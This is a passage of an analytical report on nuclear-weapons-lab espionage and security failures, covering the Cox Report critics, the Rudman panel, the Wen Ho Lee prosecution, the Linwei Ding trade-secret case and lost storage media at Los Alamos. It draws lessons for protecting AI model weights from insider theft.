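The Stanford paper criticized the Cox Report for rarely distinguishing between what China had stolen, what it had read in public sources and what it had worked out for itself. The paper also noted that the walk-in document could show that China had classified information, but not where the leak had occurred.

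The critics also found factual errors. The Cox Report said that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, although it had deployed several types, as one of the committee's members acknowledged. According to Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying, They Beg to Differ*, the committee included no nuclear weapons experts. The critics had plenty of expertise, but some also had close ties to the laboratories. Michael May, who edited the critique, had directed Livermore, and one of its authors still worked there.

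Nicholas Rostow, who had been the Cox committee's deputy staff director, replied that almost all of its important findings relied on classified evidence. The Stanford paper had already conceded that such evidence might exist. But Walpole's team and Jeremiah's panel also had access to highly sensitive intelligence and reached more cautious conclusions, which is a good reason to prefer their version.

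Garwin argued mainly that China would not want to build a W-88 even if it had every detail. The warhead's narrow cone lets it fall accurately through wind, and the United States needs that accuracy to destroy missile silos. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, and it relied on the threat of retaliation against cities, which are much easier to hit. A narrow cone would force China to make the bomb itself smaller or to put heavy ballast in the nose. China would also have to reproduce the fuzes, electronics and tritium storage, which Garwin thought might be harder than reproducing the explosive parts.

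He was equally sceptical about stolen computer codes. A code that simulates a thermonuclear explosion is only approximate, and designers adjust it to match the results of real tests. China had stopped testing in July 1996, so it would have had no way to check a new weapon designed with American codes.

Garwin makes a strong case that China would not copy the W-88, but the intelligence agencies thought China was probably adapting what it had learned. A designer can save years by knowing which approaches worked for someone else. Garwin's point about testing also applies better to codes stolen after 1996 than to the W-88 data, which China already had when it began its test series in 1992.

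The Cox committee argued that China could not have developed advanced warheads by itself in 45 tests, when France had carried out 210 and the United States about 1,030. Garwin replied that Britain had also carried out 45. China's scientists were clearly capable, since they had gone from their first atomic bomb to their first thermonuclear one in little more than two years. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited the Chinese programme, also believed that it had made important advances without espionage. He relied partly on what Chinese weapons scientists told him, and they had a reason to take the credit.

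Garwin and Panofsky wrote in *Nuclear Secrets* (1999) that China had tested a device that was larger than the W-88 but worked on somewhat similar principles. They knew of no evidence that it derived directly from stolen information. Indirect influence would be very hard to detect from outside.

### Which claims hold up

The table sorts the main claims by the public evidence for them. "Confirmed" means that American officials who saw the classified evidence agreed with the claim, or that a court accepted a guilty plea. China denied stealing anything.

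| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China obtained classified warhead information by espionage | Confirmed | Damage assessment and Jeremiah review |
| It had at least basic design information on the W-88 | Confirmed | Damage assessment and Jeremiah review |
| A Los Alamos scientist passed classified research to China | Confirmed | Peter Lee's guilty plea |
| Espionage accelerated China's weapons programme | Disputed | "Probably", according to the agencies; Stanford authors saw no way to judge |
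| China's design knowledge equalled America's because of theft | Disputed | Cox committee's judgement; Garwin and Panofsky call it incorrect |
| China obtained blueprints | Unsupported | The agencies did not know |
| The W-88 information came from a laboratory | Unsupported | No public evidence of the source |

In April 1999 the FBI widened its investigation beyond Los Alamos. By October 2000, according to CRS, the press was reporting that the investigation had shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors. The agencies had apparently concluded that Chinese spies had obtained more missile technology, including heat shield details, than nuclear weapon secrets. A warhead has to fit its missile, so the Navy and its contractors would have needed some of the same W-88 data as the warhead's designers. Los Alamos is therefore only one of several possible sources of the leak.

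### The Rudman panel's findings

President Clinton had meanwhile asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the laboratories. Former senator Warren Rudman led the four-member panel, which also included Sidney Drell. In about 90 days, the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reviewed over 700 documents, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999).

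The panel blamed much of the trouble on DOE's structure. Sandia had answered to nine different DOE security organisations. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they invariably answered, "It depends." DOE had also had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A task force produced security reforms for Secretary James Watkins in 1990, but they faded under the next administration. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another set in 1996, which the department dropped after he left.

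The panel also thought that scientists and managers did not take security seriously enough. Its examples included the following:

- Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed security officer, on and off duty. In fiscal year 1997 the whole department budgeted only $3.7 million for counterintelligence and spent just $2.3 million of it.
- One weapons laboratory had given Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information. Some people had clearances for secure areas only because these shortened the walk from their cars.
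- Officials at one laboratory at first refused to fix a weakness because nobody had assigned a probability to the loss of information, only shown that it was possible.
- In 1986 inspectors warned that a user at a weapons laboratory could remove a file's classified status and move it to the open part of the computer system without detection. In April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that someone had moved classified weapons codes to an unclassified system at Los Alamos.

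The last example is the most relevant to AI models. DOE had known for 13 years that an authorised user could move secrets across the boundary between its computers. Garwin noted that even simple logs of who opened and copied files would have helped deter such transfers or catch whoever made them.

Most of these examples are evidence that theft was possible, not that it happened. The panel acknowledged that its hard evidence showed only sporadic penetrations by foreign spies, but a department with poor records and little counterintelligence would miss many of them.

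The panel agreed with Walpole and Jeremiah about the damage. It criticised politicians on both sides for exaggeration and complained that "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster", according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, which reprints the findings. The panel was just as critical of Richardson's public assurance that the nation's nuclear secrets were now safe.

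The panel's argument for reorganisation was weaker than its account of the problems. It said that NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had combined good science with respectable security, and called the contrast with DOE a controlled experiment "of a sort." But those agencies did different work and held different secrets, and the panel offered no measure of how often each had lost information. Their structure may have had little to do with their better records.

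### From the 1998 directive to NNSA

In February 1998, almost a year before the W-88 case became public, President Clinton had ordered DOE to strengthen its counterintelligence. The Rudman panel said it had never seen an agency resist a presidential security directive the way DOE resisted this one, Presidential Decision Directive 61. Richardson approved improvements in November, and the department began to carry them out in December. The Cox committee predicted that the new programme would not be even minimally effective before 2000.

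The Rudman panel wanted Congress to go further and put the weapons work in a new body, either semi-autonomous within DOE or independent of it. It insisted that the laboratories should never come under the Department of Defense. Congress chose the semi-autonomous option in September 1999, and the new National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began work on 1 March 2000. The laboratories got a shorter chain of command, but private contractors still employed their staff.

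Rudman and his colleagues had warned that reorganisation alone "almost certainly will not be sufficient", because security depended mainly on the attitudes of laboratory staff. Later events support their warning, since Los Alamos lost track of classified storage media under NNSA too, and auditors continued to find weaknesses.

Another problem emerged in April 2003, when a counterintelligence official at Livermore resigned. The official, a former FBI agent, had had a relationship with an FBI informant who had just been arrested in a case about secret documents. CRS reports that the relationship lasted until 1999, six years after he joined the laboratory. Livermore said the FBI had given it no sign that the laboratory's classified information was compromised, and prosecutors never charged the informant with espionage. NNSA can't fairly be blamed for the relationship, which ended before the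 agency existed, but creating the agency had not led anyone to discover it.

It is hard to say how much the reorganisation improved security overall, because a fall in the number of known thefts could mean that fewer occurred or that investigators found fewer.

### Late discovery and uncertain value

The owner of a copied secret, like the owner of copied model weights, may notice nothing until the thief uses it or talks about it. Peter Lee confessed twelve years after his lecture in China. The walk-in document dated from 1988, and the CIA learned of its contents in 1995 only because somebody chose to deliver it. The government sometimes finds out sooner, as it did within several months when neutron bomb information was stolen from Livermore in the late 1970s.

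Finding the source of a leak is difficult when many people in several organisations have legitimate access to the same facts, as they did with the W-88 warhead. Model weights are easier to protect in this respect because they are useful only as a complete file. A laboratory could limit access to a few people and log every time someone opened or copied the file, though logging would have to start before a theft. Johnston and colleagues favoured very strict protection for the truly sensitive information and fewer restrictions on the rest, which would suit a laboratory with one valuable model and thousands of ordinary research files.

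The value of stolen weapon information depends on what the thief can build. China had experienced designers, factories and, until 1996, a test site, so it could use even partial information. A country without these would need far more help. Garwin nevertheless thought the leak of a simple, older design to a new nuclear state was probably the greater danger. Testing seems to matter even to an experienced programme. In *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push for a completely new nuclear arsenal*, Cohen and Atwood report that American intelligence agencies believe China has conducted at least one covert explosive test in recent years while developing a new generation of weapons.

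A state that stole a model's weights could test and use the model immediately. If the owner took seven years to discover the theft, as the United States did with the W-88 document, the model would be obsolete by then and the thief would already have had its full benefit.

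## The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected of giving China the W-88 data, copied nuclear weapons software onto portable tapes between 1993 and 1997. Nobody discovered this until 1999. The government jailed him for nine months before he pleaded guilty to one felony in September 2000. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. *The Bellows Report* (2000), an internal Justice Department review led by federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, is the most detailed account of the investigation. His team collected about 42,000 pages of documents and conducted about 170 interviews.

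### How the inquiry settled on Lee

Lee, a naturalised American from Taiwan, worked on computer codes in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. The FBI first investigated him from 1982 to 1984. According to CRS, he had telephoned Gwo-Bao Min, the suspect in the theft of neutron bomb data from Livermore, in 1982, though Lee said he had not known that Min was under investigation. Bellows thought the FBI handled this first inquiry well. But the FBI never formally gave DOE the damaging information it had gathered, and that information might have led the department to revoke Lee's clearance.

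In 1995 DOE asked a panel of weapons experts to study the new intelligence about the W-88. The panel concluded that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information. The department's intelligence office then started an "administrative inquiry" to find the source, with a single investigator and one agent on loan from the FBI. Bellows thought the FBI should have taken over at this point, since finding a spy was its job. Instead the Bureau closed its own preliminary inquiry into Lee and waited for DOE to name a suspect.

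DOE delivered a 41-page report to the FBI on 28 May 1996. Early drafts had identified a wide range of potential suspects, but the final version concentrated on Lee and his wife, Sylvia. It claimed that nobody else the inquiry had identified combined opportunity, motivation and legitimate access. It also misrepresented the panel's findings, so the FBI thought China had obtained more than the panel had established. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter by Bellows and his team, says the inquiry should have been a sieve that left several suspects, but became a funnel that left only the Lees. The FBI did not investigate other employees in the DOE report who had also had access to the data and travelled to China.

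The FBI opened a full investigation of Lee and then neglected it. For much of the time, it was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence programme. Headquarters sent two more agents to work on the case, but the office gave both other assignments.

### What he copied

According to the indictment, Lee moved large collections of files in 1993 and 1994 from the classified part of the Los Alamos computer system to the open part. His own computer had no tape drive, so he used a colleague's, outside the secure area, to copy the files onto nine tapes. In 1997 he made a tenth, which investigators called Tape N. The files included source code for programs that simulate nuclear explosions, and input files giving the dimensions and materials of actual weapons. The tapes held about 800 megabytes, a thousandth the size of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier table of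 copying times.

Nothing on the network stopped Lee from moving classified files to unclassified computers. The Cox committee found that the laboratories had no procedures to prevent or detect such transfers, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Confronted by Clinton and Congress Over Security, Richardson Drops Objections* (1999). Inspectors had warned about this weakness in 1986, seven years before he began.

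The FBI could have found the files earlier, which might have stopped Lee from making Tape N. One of its lawyers advised in 1996 that a search of Lee's office computer would require an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs secret searches in spying cases. But Lee had signed waivers in 1995 that allowed monitoring of his work computers, and the FBI learned of them only years later. Bellows concluded that agents could lawfully have searched the files at any time from 1994 to 1998.

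In August 1997, Justice Department lawyers refused to seek a surveillance order because they did not think the FBI had shown probable cause. Bellows thought the facts in front of them did show it. But he also thought no court should have received the application, because it repeated DOE's false account of what China had obtained.

The FBI at first insisted that Lee keep his access to classified material because it did not want to alert him to the investigation. On 12 August 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told DOE that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave his access in place, but the department did nothing until December 1998. During most of the full investigation, Lee could enter a vault with 50,000 classified documents and use X Division's classified computers, and nobody was monitoring him. In his executive summary, Bellows attributes this partly to officials' habit of asking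 what Lee was working on instead of what he could open. An administrator who reviews access to model weights could easily make the same mistake, because people often keep permissions after they leave the job that required them.

### Dismissal, detention and plea

A DOE contractor gave Lee a polygraph test on 23 December 1998 and wrongly reported that he had passed. On 5 March 1999, Lee let FBI agents search his office, and the search eventually led to his prosecution. Two days later, other agents interrogated him, aiming to leave him "in despair", and made threatening references to electrocution. Los Alamos dismissed him on 8 March.

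A grand jury indicted Lee that December on 59 counts. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act, with a possible life sentence for each, and 20 were under the Espionage Act. Judge James Parker refused bail after weapons officials testified that the tapes could do great harm in the wrong hands. FBI agent Robert Messemer also testified that Lee had falsely told the colleague whose tape drive he borrowed that he wanted to download a résumé. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*.

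The case for holding Lee collapsed in August 2000. Messemer admitted that the colleague had not mentioned a résumé. John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, testified that almost all the information on the tapes was already public. Parker decided to grant bail, but an appeals court delayed Lee's release while it considered the government's objections.

On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58. Parker sentenced him to time served and apologised for the unfair way the executive branch had held him in custody. The plea deal required Lee to tell investigators what had happened to the tapes, seven of which were missing. He said he had thrown them away at the laboratory. The FBI dug through the local landfill but did not find them.

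Lee had also sued the government for leaking his name and personal information to the press. The case ended in June 2006 with a settlement of about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000, and five news organisations, which Lee had not sued, paid $750,000. Their reporters had refused to name their sources, and some faced fines for contempt of court. The government did not admit wrongdoing.

The evidence shows a serious breach. An employee with a security clearance put weapons codes on an open network and carried copies away, and his employer did not notice for more than five years. He deleted many of the files from the open network in early 1999, after investigators questioned him, which suggests he knew he had broken the rules.

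The government never showed that Lee gave the tapes to anyone. Lee said he had made them to protect his work from computer failures, while prosecutors suggested that he wanted them to help him find a job abroad. What happened to the missing tapes remains uncertain, but they cannot explain the leak that started the investigation, because China's document about the W-88 dated from 1988, five years before Lee began copying.

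### The evidence of ethnic bias

In 1995, DOE investigators wrote a plan that proposed, as an early step, listing Americans "of Chinese heritage" who had helped with the design, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2001). Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, called ethnicity "a major factor" in the case against Lee. According to Time, he told reporters that 13 white scientists had made the same visits to China and met the same people, but none had been investigated. Vrooman had a grievance, since the Energy Secretary had recommended a week earlier that the laboratory discipline him over the case. But he later repeated the claim under oath, and a second former security official made a similar sworn statement.

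Daniel Bruno, the DOE investigator who picked out Lee, denied that ethnicity had influenced him. In an interview that Loeb (2000) reported, he pointed to "anomalies" in Lee's record, including a phone call to another espionage suspect and close contact with visiting Chinese scientists. Bellows found no evidence of racial bias. He thought the 1995 plan reflected China's practice of recruiting ethnic Chinese, and that DOE fixed on Lee because he was under suspicion before the inquiry began. Bellows finished his report in May 2000, before the two officials made their sworn statements.

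Lee's history gave investigators a reason to look at him, and Vrooman's 13 scientists may not have had a similar history. But Bellows concedes in his explanation of the plan that ancestry was one of its criteria. An inquiry that starts with people of one ancestry is likely to find its suspect among them, even if nobody involved is hostile to them. The Federation of American Scientists (2001), which had supported Lee, considered the Bellows report generally scrupulous but weak on this subject. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy expert at the Federation, pointed out that prejudice does not always leave signs that a reviewer can document.

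Parker had ordered the government to give him internal documents about whether it had singled Lee out. A ruling might have settled more of this, but Lee entered his plea before Parker could make one.

### Why espionage is hard to prove

The most serious charges against Lee, under the Atomic Energy Act, required proof that he intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Copying files does not prove either intent. When Parker made prosecutors specify whom Lee had meant to help, they listed eight possible beneficiaries, including Australia and Switzerland, where he might have looked for work. Lee pleaded guilty to a count that was much easier to prove, because it required only that he had knowingly kept defence information without permission.

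A trial can also expose the secret the government is trying to protect. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve summaries in place of secret documents. If the summaries would deprive the defendant of a fair trial, the government must choose between disclosing the documents and giving up some or all of its case. Parker had ruled that some of the tapes' contents were relevant to Lee's defence. Freeh later told senators that the risk of disclosure was one reason for accepting the plea. The same problem affected the case of Peter Lee, the physicist who had given Chinese scientists classified laser research. He also admitted lecturing in China about radar that could track submarines, but the Navy did not want that technology discussed in open court, according to CRS.

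The classification of Wen Ho Lee's files is disputed. CRS describes them as "not classified at the time", while Bellows described them as some of the nation's most prized nuclear secrets. Los Alamos had marked the files "protect as restricted data", a label for computer output that nobody had yet reviewed. Staff had to protect such files, though less strictly than formally classified ones, and the laboratory gave them higher classifications only after it found out about the tapes. Weapons design information counts as Restricted Data even if nobody has marked it, so the label did not determine the files' legal status, but it helped Lee argue that he had not known how sensitive they were.

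The table compares his case with four others from the weapons laboratories.

| Scientist | Main allegation | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwo-Bao Min, Livermore | Gave China neutron bomb data | Too little for a charge | Lost his job |
| Peter Lee, formerly Los Alamos | Described classified laser research in China | Confession | Guilty plea in 1997; a year in a halfway house |
| Wen Ho Lee, Los Alamos | Copied weapons codes | Computer files and records | Guilty plea to one count in 2000; time served |
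| Pedro Mascheroni, formerly Los Alamos | Offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons | Dealings with an undercover FBI agent | Guilty plea in 2013; five years in prison |
| Turab Lookman, Los Alamos | Hid his application to a Chinese recruitment programme | False answers to officials | Guilty plea in 2020; five years' probation and a $75,000 fine |

Prosecutors did not win any of these cases by tracing a leaked secret back to whoever passed it on. Their best evidence of intent was against Mascheroni, because the FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official could record what Mascheroni offered. No real Venezuelan official took part. Lookman was convicted only of lying, and prosecutors did not accuse him of giving China any secrets.

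### Which laws could reach copied weights

If a laboratory scientist copied the weights of an unreleased, unclassified model and took them home, several federal laws might apply. Each requires proof of different facts about the file and the scientist.

| Law | What the file must be | What the scientist must have done | Would it cover unclassified weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted Data | For the gravest charges, acted to injure the US or help a foreign nation | No, unless the model turns out to contain nuclear secrets |
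| Espionage Act | Closely held national defence information | Knowingly kept it or passed it on without permission | Possibly, if the model has a military use |
| Economic espionage | A trade secret | Intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent | Yes, if the owner keeps them secret |
| Theft of trade secrets | A trade secret related to a product or service in commerce | Meant to benefit someone other than the owner, knowing or intending that this would harm the owner | Yes, for most commercial models |
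| Theft of government property | Something of value that the government owns | Knowingly taken it for himself or someone else | Perhaps; courts disagree about copied information |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Data on a protected computer | Opened files he had no right to open | Usually not, if his account could open them |
| Export controls | On a list of controlled technology | Knowingly sent it abroad without a required licence | Only if officials have listed such models |

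The computer fraud law is of limited use against insiders. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not violate it by misusing information they were entitled to open. A project member who copies a checkpoint from a shared folder would probably have that defence. Export rules are also uncertain. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

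Trade-secret law is the best fit for an unclassified model. It covers information, classified or not, that has economic value because others do not have it, provided that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights would be easier to discuss in court than a warhead design, since prosecutors could show that two files were identical by comparing their hashes, without revealing the weights themselves. But the law also requires a link to commerce, which might exclude a model that a laboratory built only for its own research. The economic espionage law does not require that link, but it does require proof of a benefit to a foreign government.

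### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software of the supercomputers on which Google trains AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. As far as the charges show, he did not take model weights. Counts of the files range from 500 to more than 1,000. Meanwhile, he was seeking business in China, where he founded the company Zhisuan in 2023. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it appear he was at work, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

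In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He had ruled in 2025 that the law did not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to prove that when Ding uploaded the files, he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found evidence only of a later plan, from September to December 2023, to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

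The trade-secret convictions survived because they required no link to a government. Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a serious theft.

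By late October the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his trade-secret conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The government has also used sanctions, which do not require a jury. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms under a law against trade-secret theft. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions can make stolen technology harder to sell, but they would matter little to an intelligence service that wanted to run a stolen model itself.

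Chhabria's reasoning would make it hard to convict a laboratory scientist of economic espionage if he copied weights first and looked for a foreign buyer later. Giving the file to a foreign government could be a separate offence, but investigators would have to discover the transfer. Until then, ordinary trade-secret theft would be the easier charge, and Ding's sentence suggests the punishment might be light.

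A laboratory scientist might also have a better defence than Ding. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and the jury rejected this. Google has an obvious interest in keeping its designs from competitors, but Frontier's users promise to try to publish their results, and project members can copy checkpoints to their own laptops without asking anyone. A defence lawyer could argue that the scientist reasonably thought the weights were meant for release, or that the laboratory had not made a reasonable effort to keep them secret. To prevent that argument, the laboratory would have to tell the project's members in writing that the model was secret, and restrict copying before training began.

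## Lost storage media at Los Alamos and the cost of security rules to science

Los Alamos had three more scandals over portable storage media after investigators discovered Wen Ho Lee's tapes in 1999. Two hard drives went missing in 2000. In 2004 staff reported the loss of two disks that had never existed, and the director shut down most of the laboratory. In 2006 a subcontractor's employee took classified files home on a thumb drive. All three cases exposed weak controls, and the 2004 shutdown also gives some idea of how much research a security measure can delay.

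### The missing hard drives of 2000

The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, or NEST, trains to find and disable nuclear bombs in terrorist hands. In 2000 its members at Los Alamos kept laptop hard drives in a vault in X Division, the weapons design division where Lee had worked. Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards. On 7 May staff noticed that two were missing, but the laboratory's director did not find out until 1 June. On 16 June both drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the division's secure area.

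Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton reviewed the case for President Clinton and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) could not establish whether someone had stolen the drives or mislaid them. The drives might have been missing since January. Their contents could have helped a hostile country design a nuclear weapon.

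The laboratory had not kept track of who took the drives out of the vault, which NEST shared with another programme. Baker and Hamilton recommended sign-out procedures, bar codes on disks, separate vaults and encryption. Encryption would have helped most after a theft, because a thief could not have read the drives without the key. Richardson had already ordered vault logs and encryption of some media on 19 June.

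Staff also took more than three weeks to report the loss, although the rules gave them eight hours. Some employees argued that the drives were not really missing until 30 May, when the team established that a sister laboratory did not have them for an exercise. Managers disagreed. Baker and Hamilton thought that anyone who found such a delay acceptable either did not understand the rule or did not respect it.

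Nobody was clearly in charge of NEST's security. Some DOE officials thought the laboratory was responsible, while the laboratory's managers thought DOE was, especially after Richardson appointed a "security czar". The University of California's contract made the university responsible, but the former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories told the reviewers he had not known this.

Baker and Hamilton accepted that the documents on the drives were correctly classified as Secret Restricted Data. But they argued that storing so many on one small drive created a greater risk than any single document, and that DOE should classify such collections by their combined sensitivity. By the same reasoning, a model trained on thousands of secret documents may need stronger protection than any single document.

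The reviewers were more worried about morale than about any other known effect of the case. FBI agents had put up crime-scene tape in the offices, and some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. One employee claimed that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the laboratory's computing scientists in three years. The figure is unverified, but others also described or feared an exodus. Some of the new rules were impractical. For example, some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, and presumably nobody could leave a classified computer running unattended.

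Baker and Hamilton advised DOE to drop its "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes because employees who fear prosecution will hide their errors, as some did four years later.

### The disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004 staff reported two classified computer disks missing. Investigators eventually found that nobody had made them, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). Someone had created inventory numbers for the disks, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to cover the mistake. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, said someone had signed an inventory sheet although nobody had taken an inventory. The laboratory fired two people, SecurityInfoWatch reported.

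The inventory had therefore failed without any loss of secrets. In late 2003 Los Alamos had more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media, such as disks, removable hard drives and CDs. After earlier reports of missing items, it moved much of the information to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which left about 35,000 pieces. It destroyed about 15,000 more during the shutdown and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 central libraries. Security specialists ran these libraries and counted the contents every day until February 2005, when NNSA relaxed the rule to every week.

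These changes were sensible because having fewer disks leaves fewer to lose, and a specialist whose main job is to count them is less likely to sign a false inventory than a scientist with other work to do. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had already announced in May 2004 that DOE would move its classified computing to diskless workstations, which keep their data on a central server and have no removable storage. Los Alamos expected a larger classified network to bring its holdings below 5,000 pieces. But this approach makes the network's protections more important, since someone at a workstation may be able to reach information that used to be on thousands of disks.

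NNSA announced that it had penalised the University of California by cutting its management fee for fiscal year 2004 to $2.9 million, a third of the maximum.

### What the 2004 shutdown cost

Nanos stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July 2004 and almost all other work the next day. The disks were one reason, and another was a laser accident on 14 July that permanently injured a student's eye. Laboratory officials said that in that case, too, employees had ignored procedures and then tried to hide what had happened. Los Alamos had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002.

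Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted the least risky first.

| Risk | Examples | Activities | When they resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Office work, unclassified computing | 341 | All by 18 August 2004 |
| Moderate | Light laboratory work | 25 | All by 16 December 2004 |
| High | Nuclear materials, classified media | 18 | Mostly October 2004 to February 2005 |

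The shutdown officially ended on 27 May 2005, after more than ten months. A few important and hazardous activities, such as explosive tests for the weapons programme, had continued throughout under special supervision.

The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and NNSA at up to $370 million. The gap is so large partly because they treated partly open departments differently. GAO illustrates this with an imaginary department that spends $10,000 a day on labour, with 40 per cent going to low-risk work, 50 per cent to moderate-risk and 10 per cent to high-risk.

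| Stage | Daily cost, laboratory's method | Daily cost, NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stopped | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work resumed | $1,000 | $10,000 |

NNSA counted the whole department as closed until its last activity restarted, so its figure includes the pay of many people who had returned to their normal jobs. NNSA's chief, Linton Brooks, told a House subcommittee that an earlier version of the figure "represents an upper limit", according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos laboratory shutdown cost up to $367 million* (2005). NNSA also included $154 million for management and other support, while the laboratory's estimate included $23 million.

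GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate and that nobody could calculate the true cost, because the laboratory had not recorded how its employees spent their time. The laboratory said that reconstructing its records from October 2004 alone would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. GAO calculated that including all support costs would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about $155 million, roughly 8 per cent of a year's operating costs. The true cost is probably closer to $155 million than to $370 million, since about 90 per cent of the activities had resumed within five weeks.

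Neither estimate includes the cost of later delays. A design review for the refurbished W76 warhead took place three months late. Sandia could not make 300 components called neutron generators because Los Alamos had stopped supplying parts. The laboratory sent visiting researchers home from its high magnetic field facility, and some international nuclear inspectors started work without the training course Los Alamos normally gave them. The supercomputers stayed on, and Livermore could still use them, but Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September. Almost all the delayed programmes had caught up by the end of fiscal year 2005, according to their managers, though some had less time left to analyse test results or fix problems.

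The estimates also leave out the cost of replacing staff who left. Nanos had angered many scientists by blaming a "cowboy" culture, and he left the director's job in May 2005. Brad Holian, a physicist at Los Alamos, argued in *Physics Today* in December 2004 that the laboratory's safety and security record was no worse than that of similar institutions. Critics blamed the shutdown for a wave of retirements, but older employees were also worried about their pensions because the government was about to choose a new contractor. No published figure separates the two causes.

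The laboratory did benefit from a thorough inspection during the shutdown. Its teams found 430 problems that they had to fix before work could resume and 3,047 that could wait. Many of these concerned safety, so it would be unfair to attribute all the losses from the shutdown to protecting secrets.

DOE's other sites provide a rough comparison. On 23 July the department ordered them to stop work with their most sensitive classified removable media until they had counted it, and almost all resumed within six weeks. They reported a combined cost of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. These figures are mostly estimates, and the other sites, unlike Los Alamos, had not reported missing disks. Still, if Los Alamos had only needed to check its disks, it could probably have done so for much less than $121 million.

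### The thumb drive of 2006

On 17 October 2006 police in Los Alamos answered a domestic disturbance call at the home of Jessica Quintana, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big nuclear fine proposed for UC*. The police searched the home as part of a drug investigation and found a thumb drive with classified files. Three days later the FBI also found classified printouts there. The laboratory had not noticed that anything was missing.

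Quintana had worked for a subcontractor that was scanning old weapons documents into a searchable archive. She admitted that on 27 July she printed some documents in a secure area, copied others to the drive and took everything home in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007). Swartz reports in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced* that Quintana wanted to catch up on her work. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation.

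Gregory Friedman, DOE's inspector general, investigated how this had been possible. After the discovery of Lee's tapes, the Energy Secretary had ordered the weapons laboratories to make it physically impossible to copy classified information to unclassified devices. Friedman found in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* that DOE had never written this order into its permanent rules. The computers in Quintana's vault had open USB ports, as did machines in many of the laboratory's other classified areas.

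Staff knew that open computer ports were a security risk. Some offices covered their ports with tamper-evident tape, and others disabled them with software, but the laboratory never adopted one solution everywhere. In an email discussion in the spring of 2006, one employee warned that anyone could easily connect a storage device to an open port and copy files onto it.

Two other precautions would have helped. Los Alamos had bought lockable racks for its classified computers after an earlier incident, but managers decided not to lock the ones inside vaults. Locking them would probably have stopped Quintana from reaching the ports. She also had access to a classified printer, which she did not need, because the person who managed the system gave every user access. The vault was so noisy that her colleagues could not hear the printer running.

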